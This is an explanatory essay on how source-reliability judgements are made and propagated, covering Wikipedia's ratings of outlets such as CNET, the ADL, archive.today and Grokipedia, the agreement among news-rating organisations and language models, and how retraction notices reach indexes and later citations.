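Wikipedia's editors rate CNET, a technology news site, separately for three periods. They consider it generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought it. They thought its standards slipped over the next two years, but reached no consensus on its reliability for that period. They rate it generally unreliable from November 2022, because it began using AI to produce articles quickly and many contained errors. After reporters exposed the practice in January 2023, CNET reviewed 77 of the articles and corrected 41.

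CNET later defended its editorial standards and said it was no longer using AI to create new content. Wikipedia's rating partly addresses that objection because it is divided by date, which leaves the site's older reporting usable. Under the perennial sources list's rules, a change in a source does not affect its earlier work. But the third period has no end date, and Red Ventures sold CNET in 2024. If standards have recovered since then, the rating will stay wrong until someone has it reconsidered.

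The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has a rating that varies by topic. In a May 2024 copy of the list it was generally reliable, with a note that some editors considered it biased on Israel and Palestine. The following month, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, the list divided its work into three:

- On the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic, the ADL is generally unreliable.
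- On antisemitism that has nothing to do with Israel or Zionism, it is roughly reliable.
- Its database of hate symbols is reliable for the existence of a symbol and simple facts about it, but not for the symbol's history.

The evidence against the ADL included a change in method that led it to count some pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents, and public statements by its chief executive that its staff had criticised. One of the administrators who assessed the discussion found that the ADL had published misinformation on the conflict without retracting it. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. Dov Waxman, a professor of Israel studies, worried about what would happen to Jewish Americans if journalists stopped using the ADL's figures.

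In 2025 the journalist Stephen Harrison defended the editors in *Slate*. He pointed out that they could still cite the ADL on topics outside the conflict, although headlines had suggested a complete ban. He also thought editors could explain better why they treat advocacy groups this way. Separate ratings are surely more accurate than one rating for the whole organisation, but they aren't easy to apply. For example, a national count of antisemitic incidents that includes some protests falls under both ratings.

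An AI search tool's allowed-domain settings can't reproduce either kind of split, because CNET's articles from 2015 and 2023 are on the same domain.

### archive.today and Grokipedia

In February 2026 editors deprecated archive.today, a website that stores copies of other web pages and is unconnected to the better-known Internet Archive. Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that Wikipedia linked to the site almost 690,000 times, mostly so that readers could check a source after the original page had vanished. In January the site's operator had attacked a small blog, using a script that made visitors' browsers flood it with requests. Editors opened a request for comment on 7 February, and more than 200 took part.

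The main objection to deprecation was that some pages survive only on archive.today, so removing the links would leave claims unsupported. Supporters also valued the site because it gets around paywalls, as heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* notes. On 18 February, however, editors found that the operator had replaced one of his own aliases with the name of the blog's owner in some stored pages. The discussion closed two days later with a decision to deprecate the site, remove the links and eventually blacklist it.

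One editor objected afterwards that a single odd episode didn't prove general tampering, and that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the episode was reported. (Mitchsavl's dates suggest a longer gap.) Mitchsavl replied that the site had a longer history. Editors had blacklisted it in 2013, partly because unauthorised software was adding links to it, and had lifted the blacklisting in 2016.

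The objector was right that nobody had shown widespread tampering. But people rely on an archive when the original page no longer exists, so they can't check the copy against it. A newspaper can remain trusted after a false story if it corrects the error, but once an archive's owner has rewritten even a few pages, readers can't tell which others to trust. This is one of the clearest cases for judging a source as a whole.

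xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, and within four days Wikipedia had a filter that could warn editors who tried to link to it. According to The Chenab Times' *Wikipedia Declares 'Grokipedia' an Unreliable Source* (2026), editors' discussions about Grokipedia concluded in late 2025. Editors argued that language models invent things and make it hard to trace a statement to a source. They also objected that outsiders could not edit or challenge the articles directly, and that some entries were close copies of Wikipedia's. If Wikipedia cited one of those copies, its own text would appear to confirm itself. Editors rate Wikipedia itself as generally unreliable for a similar reason.

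Supporters of Grokipedia's approach answered that traditional encyclopedias are slow and overcautious. Editors replied that speed is no use if nobody can verify the result. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, criticises the project but sees some value in its use of people's own writing, which could help cover subjects that secondary sources rarely do, such as the careers of journalists.

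Later evidence supports the worry about transparency. Lawfare reviewed ten edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales that Grokipedia had recorded as approved in its first week. Grokipedia's log later listed nine of them as rejected, although the changes seemed to be in the article.

### What the ratings change

Editors act on the ratings. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) found that once editors had deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median time before a citation to it was removed fell by more than two-thirds. Across a decade of articles, such sources made up less than 1% of references.

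Older citations are harder to remove. Many citations to the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* had been in place for a long time, probably because a filter can warn editors when they add a citation, but someone has to search for existing ones. Retracted papers cause a similar problem.

Shorter lifespans don't show that the articles became more accurate. An editor can delete a citation and leave the claim, or replace it with a citation to a more respectable outlet that copied the story. Some of the fall could also be due to timing, since a recent citation can't yet have a long lifespan.

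In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found that disputes over Wikipedia's neutrality rule gradually changed who edited it. The rule requires a neutral point of view, which could mean giving every side a hearing or following the best sources even when they contradict one side. Early disputes tended to be settled in favor of following the best sources. Editors who lost them became discouraged and left, or were forced out by other editors, which made later disputes easier for the remaining editors to win. Over the years, articles on contested subjects became much more openly hostile to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Steinsson considers this an improvement in reliability.

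The process began long before 2018, so the perennial sources list is at most a late part of it. Steinsson also defines the losing camp as editors more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and conservatism. Conservatives would object to that grouping, which also makes it hard to tell how many editors left because they were wrong about, say, vaccines and how many left because they were outnumbered on politics.

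### Other languages

These decisions apply only to the English Wikipedia, and each language edition makes its own. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, several of which the English edition has deprecated. In 2022 the European Union's East StratCom Task Force, which tracks Russian disinformation, found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions still cited websites that the English edition had blacklisted. Models trained on Wikipedia in many languages, such as LLaMA, which used 20, learn from articles that followed quite different rules about sources.

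One edition's decisions sometimes spread to others. The French edition blacklisted archive.today after the English one did, but an administrator refused to block the site on every edition, saying that too many editions used it and that the English editors could not decide for all of them.

D'Ignazi and Kaltenbrunner (2026), in *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, tried to estimate the reliability of websites across Wikipedia's language editions from how editors use them, without reading what the sites publish. One of the best predictors was how long links to a site stayed in articles. The method worked well in English and other large editions, less well in medium-sized ones and unevenly in small ones. It is also partly circular in English, because editors there remove links based on the ratings that the method is meant to predict.

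### The charge of political bias

Complaints from the American right grew after 2019, when editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, including *The Epoch Times* and One America News Network. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, called the list a blacklist biased against conservative media. The Daily Signal's *Biased Wikipedia Hurls Brickbats at Fox and Newsmax* also argues that the ratings are biased, because CNN, MSNBC, *Mother Jones* and *The Nation* are rated "generally reliable" while Fox and Newsmax are not. It adds that Wikipedia's article on CNN leaves out a defamation case that CNN lost to a Navy veteran.

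Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and became one of its main critics, published proposals in September 2025 that included abolishing what he calls source blacklists. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, notes that Sanger has also argued for treating *The Epoch Times* as reliable. She thinks such arguments matter beyond Wikipedia because whoever controls its sources can influence what AI systems learn.

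In August 2025 two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened an inquiry into organised attempts to manipulate Wikipedia. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, for records that could identify editors Wikipedia had disciplined. In October Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the foundation about Wikipedia's list of source ratings. He contrasted the top rating of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a left-leaning civil rights group, with the blacklisting of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

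The Heritage example is weaker than it looks. Editors blacklisted the think tank in January 2025 after the press reported that it planned to unmask anonymous editors, so the decision was partly about safety, as was the one on archive.today. The example still shows that a low rating doesn't necessarily mean editors found a source inaccurate.

The Wikimedia Foundation says that it does not intervene when editors classify sources, though in the archive.today case it said it might intervene because of the security risk to readers. Critics therefore usually have to argue with thousands of volunteers, most of them anonymous. They complain that nobody knows who the editors are or who vetted them, but the editors have reason to fear being identified.

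McGrady gives the fullest defence of Wikipedia's source ratings. Under the guideline, editors judge whether an outlet checks facts, corrects errors and separates news from opinion, and they consider its politics only where it interferes with those things. McGrady argues that the list records sources people keep arguing about, so it will contain more unreliable right-wing outlets if people try to cite those more often. Deleting the list would not make any of them reliable. Anyone who believes universities, scientists and the mainstream press all lean left will find the same lean in an encyclopedia that summarises them.

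McGrady himself argues that the list made sense for extreme cases such as the conspiracy website InfoWars, but that editors now use it on sources that need more nuance. He says it cuts short arguments they ought to have case by case.

Wikipedia's editors do not mark down only right-wing outlets. They rate *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* generally reliable, though both have conservative editorial pages. They rate the left-wing sites Daily Kos and AlterNet generally unreliable, and have deprecated Occupy Democrats. The charge that they treat outlets unevenly is harder to dismiss, because they examine one outlet at a time, when someone complains, and no rule makes them apply the same test to its rivals. In the 2022 discussion, one editor voted to upgrade Fox, saying it was on a par with MSNBC's news, a claim the procedure had no way to check.

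A list with more right-wing outlets marked red could result from a biased rating process or from those outlets making more errors. Counting the red and green entries on each side can't show which explanation is right. Someone would have to measure the outlets' accuracy without relying on Wikipedia's editors.

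## Whether reliability ratings agree, and what agreement proves

Researchers can check a source rating directly by counting how many claims in a fair sample from the outlet are false. That is slow and expensive, so they usually compare one organisation's ratings with another's. The ratings match fairly well, which is somewhat reassuring, but raters can agree for reasons other than being right.

### How the main raters work

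Journalists at NewsGuard, an American company, give each site a score from 0 to 100 based on nine weighted criteria. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists the criteria. Five concern how a site handles information: whether it avoids repeatedly publishing false content, gathers information responsibly, corrects its errors, separates news from opinion and avoids deceptive headlines. The other four concern disclosure: who owns the site, who runs it, who writes for it and which items are advertisements. A site that scores below 60 counts as unreliable. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the ratings cover more than 35,000 sources and their users include AI providers.

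The score measures good practice, such as disclosure, as well as accuracy. Disclosure is useful because a reader who knows who owns a site can allow for the owner's interests. But a site can disclose everything and still be wrong, and a careful anonymous blog loses points for its anonymity.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website founded by Dave Van Zandt, rates political bias and factual reporting separately. Its factual scale runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Failed fact-checks count against an outlet, but according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), an outlet rated "high" may still have failed one or two without promptly correcting the error. Researchers use MBFC's ratings heavily because they are free.

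Ad Fontes Media rates an outlet by scoring a sample of its articles. At least three analysts, who describe their own politics as left, right and centre, score each article for reliability and bias. A mixed panel should cancel out some partisan bias, but not a belief that all the analysts share.

### How closely the ratings agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 websites. Three came from NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes. For the fourth, eight professional fact-checkers scored how much they trusted 60 sites. The other two were the Iffy index of unreliable sources and a compilation of existing lists of problematic sites. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

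Some of their examples show what such correlations can hide. The scores below run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
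| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A sample of outlets that runs from Reuters to Infowars will probably produce a high correlation between raters even if they disagree a good deal about the outlets in between, which are the ones people argue about. Raters all put the *New York Times* above Breitbart, but MBFC rates Common Dreams, a progressive news site, as respectable, while the fact-checkers rate it as close to worthless.

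Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one score. Most sites had no rating from most of the raters (Ad Fontes had only 283 free ratings), so they used software to estimate the missing ratings from the existing ones. They used principal component analysis to find the single scale that accounted for the most variation in the ratings, 68%. The published score excludes NewsGuard's ratings because of the company's terms, but including them made little difference.

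The combined score is 0.59 for MSNBC and 0.53 for Fox, which gives some support to the Wikipedia editor who thought in 2022 that the two were on a par. Whether Fox counts as reliable depends on the cut-off. NewsGuard's threshold is 60, so Fox's score of 57 made it unreliable. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) uses the combined score with a cut-off of 0.5, which would make Fox high-quality. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses the same score but treats everything from 0.33 to 0.66 as questionable, which would include Fox, MSNBC and the left-wing site Daily Kos.

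### Three reasons for agreement

Lin and colleagues argue that if experts using different methods rank outlets similarly, the differences between outlets may well be real. They also accept that averaging the ratings would not remove a bias that all the raters share.

Raters could share such a bias because they share criteria. Most of them value corrections, named authors and a clear line between news and opinion. Their ratings will track accuracy if these habits are more common at accurate outlets, but the raters will agree with one another even if the habits are mostly a sign of being a large, established newspaper.

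Raters also use one another's ratings. The Iffy index consists of sites that MBFC has given a low credibility rating, and the compilation of problematic sites draws on other organisations' lists, so the six sets are not independent. Science Feedback's later *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines existing evaluations to rate 24,000 websites in more than 100 countries. Its sources include MBFC, Ad Fontes, the combined score from Lin and colleagues (which already contains both), and the source discussions of several Wikipedia editions. Averaging many raters helps to cancel their separate mistakes, but it helps much less when it counts the same opinion two or three times.

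A simple model shows why a correlation can't separate these explanations. Suppose each rater's scores are the sum of three unrelated parts: the outlet's accuracy, a shared idea of respectability and the rater's own quirks. If accuracy accounts for a fraction *a* of the variation in every rater's scores, and the shared idea for a fraction *s*, then

correlation between two raters = *a* + *s*

A correlation of 0.8 could mean that *a* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.1, or the reverse. Accuracy and respectability are surely related, which makes them even harder to separate.

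### A test that could separate them

A better test would be to take random claims from outlets with high, middling and low ratings, remove anything that identifies the outlet, and have fact-checkers investigate each claim. In the model, a rater's scores correlate with measured accuracy at √*a*, which would be about 0.84 if *a* is 0.7 and 0.32 if *a* is 0.1.

Raters might agree because they share criteria or because they copy each other. To tell which, they would have to score outlets that nobody had rated before, without seeing each other's work. If they still agreed, copying couldn't be the reason.

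This test would take a lot of work. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an outlet with 3% false claims from one with 6% requires checking about 750 claims from each, and an outsider can't easily check a story that relies on anonymous sources. Nobody seems to have run the full test, although researchers have done parts of it.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, had six professional fact-checkers judge new articles from mainstream and low-quality sources, and treated the most common verdict as correct. They were testing whether searching online helps readers spot false stories, and found that it made readers more likely to believe them. Some of the articles from low-quality sources were true, though a rating of the whole outlet would have counted against them. But the researchers chose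 popular articles, which may be less accurate than an outlet's routine reporting, and the fact-checkers presumably saw who had published them.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, fact-checkers rated 207 articles that had circulated on Facebook. Facebook had oversampled articles that its software predicted to be false, so the sample can't show an outlet's normal error rate.

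Science Feedback also scores 1,571 sites, partly by dividing the number of links that fact-checkers have flagged by each site's traffic. It needs this adjustment because outlets that publish more tend to have more flagged links. The BBC appears more than 100 times in its database, largely for this reason. Counting flagged links is closer to measuring accuracy than collecting another opinion of the outlet. However, fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so an outlet they rarely check will seem more accurate than it is.

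### Language models as raters

Language models can rate news outlets at almost no cost and might offer a fresh opinion. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, revised 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or return −1 if they had no knowledge of it. Larger models returned −1 more often, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

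On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, but at only 0.50 with the combined human ratings from Lin and colleagues. Without the human ratings, the agreement among nine models from three companies would have looked like strong confirmation of their rankings. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text.

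To measure the models' political lean, the researchers subtracted the human rating from each model's rating for 2,683 sites with a known partisan audience. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by this measure. When the researchers told the models to identify as political independents, five showed no significant lean. The method uses the human ratings as a neutral baseline, so if those ratings lean one way, the estimate will be off by that amount.

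In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 sites to rate for reliability. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable, but two of them also called about a third of its reliable sites unreliable. This error was most common for right-leaning outlets. The researchers suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in training text, so a model may rate ordinary conservative journalism unreliable because it contains some of the same words. They don't think the error shows a partisan preference.

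They also tried giving the models only the address, without the homepage text. Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. Most of the information needed for a rating was apparently already in the models' weights.

*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports the highest correlations. It compared three models' credibility ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with MBFC's, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. It is unclear why these are so much higher than 0.50. The models were different, the benchmark was MBFC alone, and most of the outlets were well known, although Yang and Menczer had found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its ratings.

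The models may have memorised the answers. OpenAI's model named MBFC 88 times when explaining its ratings, and Meta's Llama named it three times. Wenzel Neves and colleagues say they can't tell whether the high correlations come from a remembered dataset or from an evaluation that draws on many sources. They also compared the models' ratings with opinion surveys. For American outlets, the models' credibility ratings correlated weakly with Democrats' trust (0.36 to 0.44) and not at all, or slightly negatively, with Republicans'. MBFC's ratings were also much closer to Democrats' views, so the models may have inherited part of their lean from the experts. These correlations don't show whether the experts are biased or Republicans trust less accurate outlets.

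*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) looks for this learned reputation inside a model that handles both images and text. The model's trust in eight news brands correlated with MBFC's ratings at 0.88, though with so few brands the plausible range ran from 0.26 to 1.00. Suppressing an internal signal associated with credibility lowered the model's score for the *New York Times* from 6.25 to 2.62, so the signal seems to affect the model's judgement rather than just correlate with it.

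### How a list comes to confirm itself

Free reliability ratings are the most widely used. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021), a collection of news articles for misinformation research, took its reliability labels only from MBFC, partly because NewsGuard charges for its ratings. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) described systems that learned to predict MBFC's labels, partly from Wikipedia's descriptions of the outlets.

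Researchers now use the combined score in the same way. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) labels articles using their website's score, but acknowledges that rating each article would be better. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* treats the scores as the correct answers for a detector of unreliable sites shared on Telegram.

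Suppose MBFC wrongly gives a small newspaper a low rating. Other websites repeat the rating, and a company trains a model on those pages. A researcher asks the model about the newspaper, gets a low score and concludes that the model's ratings agree with the experts'. The researcher then asks about a similar newspaper that nobody has rated, gets another low score and adds it to an extended list. The next model is trained on both entries, although nobody has checked a story in either newspaper.

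*LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) offers some evidence for the first half of this circle. The study gave GPT-4 only web addresses, yet the model's political labels correlated with MBFC's at 0.89 across 5,877 sites. An address rarely reveals an outlet's politics, so the model must have relied mostly on what it had learned about the outlet, whether from MBFC or elsewhere.

Extending a list by machine can still be worthwhile, because human raters can't cover the whole web. If the original list is mostly right, the extended one may be too. A detector trained on thousands of outlets can avoid repeating a rater's occasional mistakes, because a single mistake hardly affects the pattern it learns. But it will reproduce mistakes that raters make consistently. Another danger, Yang and Menczer point out, is that someone could try to influence what models learn by setting up fake websites that review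 news sources.

### Grokipedia as a test

Grokipedia shows what an encyclopedia cites when its publisher doesn't follow Wikipedia's rules. For *What did Elon change?*, two researchers at Cornell Tech collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, 99.8% of the total, between 28 and 30 October 2025. They compared these articles with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. One of the researchers is also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, but did the study independently.

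About 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a Creative Commons notice saying that they were adapted from Wikipedia. The study's most striking figures come from the other articles. Those were 3.2 times as likely as their Wikipedia counterparts to cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable", and 13 times as likely to cite at least one blacklisted source (11.7% of articles against 0.9%).

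These ratios count articles, and an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad source. Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources overall, which inflates the ratios. The extra citations can't explain the whole gap for blacklisted sources, though. Even five times as many citations, with the same mix of sources, would raise 0.9% only to about 4.4%. Counting citations instead of articles avoids this problem and gives smaller differences. Generally unreliable sources made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations, nearly twice their share on Wikipedia. Generally reliable sources made up 7.7%, about two-fifths less than on Wikipedia.

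One objection is that this comparison judges Wikipedia and its competitors by Wikipedia's own list. Wikipedia is bound to do well because its editors act on that list, and a blacklisting, like the Heritage Foundation's, doesn't necessarily mean that a source is inaccurate.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with the combined scores from Lin and colleagues. Sites scoring 0.6 or more supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or less supplied only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. These low-scoring sites included Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, which Grokipedia cited 42 times, and InfoWars, which it cited 34 times. Wikipedia cited neither.

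This mostly answers the complaint about Wikipedia marking its own work. It doesn't show that the two sets of ratings are independent measures of accuracy, because professional raters and Wikipedia's editors look for many of the same things. *What did Elon change?* describes the second set as a guide to broad public perceptions, but the scores come from experts. The surveys of Republicans suggest that the public's ratings could be quite different. Most citations on both sites have no rating in either set.

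The comparison also does not isolate the effect of Wikipedia's rules. Grokipedia has a different kind of author, longer articles and, on some topics, a different political slant, any of which could explain why it cited worse sources. The data come from Grokipedia's first days online, and the site may have changed since.

Sources can also be circular. Grokipedia contained 1,050 links to conversations between X users and the Grok chatbot, which comes from the same company. In the entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, one such link supports a sentence about the aftermath of a food contamination scandal. The conversation began with a user asking Grok to find damaging information about him. The sentence may well be true, but a rating of X as a website can't show whether it is.

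## How retractions reach, or fail to reach, later research

A retraction, unlike a source rating, is a public decision about one named paper, but it only helps people who hear about it. Notice of it has to get from the journal to the paper itself, then to a registry, several indexes and every stored copy, and different organisations handle different steps. AI developers who want to leave out retracted papers depend on the same steps as human researchers.

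### The route of a notice

A journal's editors must first decide whether to retract a paper, which can take years. The US National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that editors assess a concern within four weeks and settle most cases within 25 weeks, though it accepts that complex ones take longer. *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns*, an older study, followed 88 papers that warranted retraction and found that nine had no notice. Only five retractions met all of the researchers' criteria, which included a stated reason and a watermark that left the text readable.

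Next the publisher has to mark the paper, because many readers will find it without seeing the notice. NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title. The colon distinguishes retracted papers from articles with titles like "Retracted Teeth".

Retracted papers often carry no retraction mark in their PDFs, the version people save and pass on. Caitlin Bakker, a librarian who co-chaired the NISO working group, studied retracted papers in public health. In *NISO’s Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, Bakker (2025) reports that 57% of PDFs had no mark, compared with 13% of web pages. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a study of emergency medicine in which only 39% of retracted papers had a watermark.

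The publisher should also send a record to Crossref, where academic publishers register permanent identifiers (DOIs) for their papers. Publishers often leave retractions out of these records or report them inconsistently. Science Editor (2024) calls the resulting data "markedly incomplete" and warns that a paper may have been retracted even if its record shows no retraction.

Crossref bought the Retraction Watch database in 2023, partly to fill this gap. Retraction Watch's staff look for retractions themselves, so they can list ones that publishers never reported to Crossref. The database may also cover papers that publishers have taken down. Oppenlaender used it partly because the Association for Computing Machinery keeps removed articles in a "dark archive". The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* gives the database's size as more than 64,000 articles, though some carry only a correction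 or an expression of concern, and journals have reinstated others.

After a paper is retracted, the indexes that researchers search have to record the retraction. *Challenges in Identifying the Retracted Status of an Article* checked 150 retracted papers in six databases in 2021.

| Database | Retracted papers it covered | Papers it labelled as retracted |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 150 | 150 |
| Ovid MEDLINE | 150 | 150 |
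| Scopus | 146 | 73 |
| Web of Science | 138 | 82 |
| EBSCO CINAHL | 23 | 0 |
| ProQuest PsycINFO | 6 | 3 |

A researcher who found one of these retracted papers through PubMed would have seen a warning, while one who used Scopus would have seen one about half the time. PubMed used to be slower to record retractions. *What time-lag for a retraction search on PubMed?* found that PubMed's count of retraction notices from 2008 took 35 months to stabilize.

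The last step is for the retraction to reach other copies of the paper, which no single party controls. Many papers first appear as preprints, early versions that authors post online before a journal reviews them. infoDOCKET's *Downstream Retraction of Preprinted Research in the Life and Medical Sciences* (2022) describes a search of three large preprint servers that found 30 preprints whose journal versions had later been retracted. Only 11 mentioned the retraction, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Building Stronger Chains Together* (2022), and five of those 11 preprints had themselves been withdrawn. The other 19 gave readers no warning, though the sample is small.

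Other copies are in university repositories and on Sci-Hub, an illegal site that offers papers free. Er-Reguyeg, Boudry and Mouriaux (2024), in *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology*, looked up 151 retracted papers about eye diseases. The full texts they reached through two legal services that find free versions had a retraction label about 80% of the time. More than 20% of the full texts on the publishers' own websites had no label, so some unmarked copies elsewhere may have been accurate copies of unmarked originals.

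A PDF on a researcher's computer doesn't change when the journal retracts the paper. The reference-management programs Zotero, EndNote and Papers now use the Retraction Watch database to check for retracted papers, and a bot does something similar on Wikipedia. The publisher Wiley has also begun checking the reference lists of submitted papers against the database. These checks are probably the best fix so far, because they alert authors who can still change their citations, but they can't catch a retraction that is missing from the database.

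### How often the indexes disagree

*Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the 49,924 items that at least one source listed as retracted, only 1,593 (3%) appeared as retracted in all four.

That figure overstates the problem, because an index can't label a paper it doesn't cover. A fairer measure counts the items that one source listed as retracted and another covered with no retraction on record. There were 10,512 of these, or 21%. Scopus lacked the retraction for 32% of the listed items it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%. In the 2021 check, Web of Science had missed the retraction for about 41% of the papers it covered. It may have improved since, although the two studies used different samples.

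Some of the disagreement comes from items that shouldn't be on the list. When Schneider and colleagues examined 201 listed items by hand, 115 were retracted papers, but 59 were retraction notices that an index had wrongly marked as retracted. An AI developer who deletes everything marked as retracted could therefore also delete the notices that explain what was wrong with the papers.

*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a larger comparison of 85,392 items from 11 databases, also reports low agreement, even after allowing for what each database covers. *Scholarly Record Ontology*, from a little-known organisation called Tesseract Academy, counts 137,243 items that at least one of four registers lists as retracted. All four list 19% of them. By its count, OpenAlex, a free index of research, marks 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted research, so notices could also account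 for much of this disagreement. It also finds that Crossref's own records and the Retraction Watch data, both now published by Crossref, agree on only 72% of the items that either lists as retracted.

A developer who wants to exclude retracted papers has to choose how many of the four indexes must mark a paper as retracted before the filter removes it. Requiring only one catches the most retractions, but it also removes retraction notices and papers marked as retracted by mistake. Requiring all four misses nearly all retractions. Requiring one is probably better, provided that someone separates out the notices first.

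### The NISO practice and its uptake

NISO wrote its 2024 recommended practice to fix these handovers. It defines 23 pieces of information for the record of a retracted paper and 20 for the record of a notice, with eight in each set classed as essential. It recommends that publishers watermark the PDF, link the paper and the notice to each other, keep the notice free to read, and tell the indexes and archives that received the original. Indexes should then show "RETRACTED:" in the title, including in any reference that a user downloads.

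NISO's recommended practice gives publishers firm instructions for their own websites, but they need only consider whether to notify preprint servers and repositories that hold copies. NISO acknowledges that a publisher may not know where copies are and suggests that authors consider telling the hosts, though an author who invented the data is unlikely to do so.

Good evidence of uptake is scarce. Staff from Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis belonged to the working group, which is encouraging, but following the practice is voluntary. A year after publication, Bakker listed further adoption among the group's remaining aims. When the practice won an industry award in May 2026, NISO (2026) said it hoped for "even wider adoption" but gave no figures. NISO's *CREC (Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern) Standing Committee* lists the people who maintain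 the practice but no publishers that have adopted it. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 database check on papers retracted since June 2024, which would show whether anything has changed.

It is also unclear to what extent better labels would change what authors cite. In the ophthalmology study, papers whose titles on the publisher's website mentioned the retraction were more likely to be labeled as retracted on Google Scholar and Web of Science. But they had a median of one citation after retraction, the same as papers whose titles did not mention it. Many authors may never return to the publisher's page after saving a paper.

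### What citing authors say about the retraction

A post-retraction citation is a citation to a paper made after its retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined these citations across biomedicine. They started with the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted as of August 2020, which other papers had cited 169,434 times. To see what citing authors had written, they searched the open-access articles in PubMed Central, the US government's archive of full texts, and found 48,134 sentences or table entries that cite a retracted paper. Of these, 13,252 were in articles published after the calendar year of the retraction.

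The researchers then looked for signs that the citing authors knew of the retraction. They searched each citing sentence, and the five sentences on either side, for words beginning "retract" or "withdr". They searched only the citing sentence for the word "error". They also looked for articles that cited the retraction notice alongside the paper. They checked the matches by hand and removed 100 false ones, such as "withdrawal symptoms". If an article acknowledged the retraction once, they counted all its mentions of that paper as acknowledging it.

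Even under this generous rule, only 722 contexts acknowledged the retraction, or 5.4%. The number of silent contexts for each acknowledging one is

(13,252 − 722) / 722 = 12,530 / 722 ≈ 17

The ratio is higher when each pairing of a citing article with a retracted paper counts once, however often the article mentions the paper. There were 9,405 such pairs in the main text of articles. The citing article acknowledged the retraction in 422 of them and did not in 8,983, a ratio of about 21 to one. Most articles in both groups mention the paper only once, but 32% of the pairs with an acknowledgment had more than one mention, against 21% of those without. Counting by sentence therefore gives more weight to articles that acknowledge the retraction.

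Some authors had an excuse for not mentioning a retraction. Hsiao and Schneider cite a median of 224 days between submission and publication at medical journals, with a maximum of 1,034, so an article published in January could easily cite a paper retracted the previous December. They also checked only the text around each citation, so an author who marked the paper as retracted only in the reference list would apparently count as not mentioning it. These two factors seem unlikely to explain most of the 94.6% of citations that didn't acknowledge the retraction, especially as other studies get similar results. Bakker gives about 5% as the usual share of citations that acknowledge a retraction.

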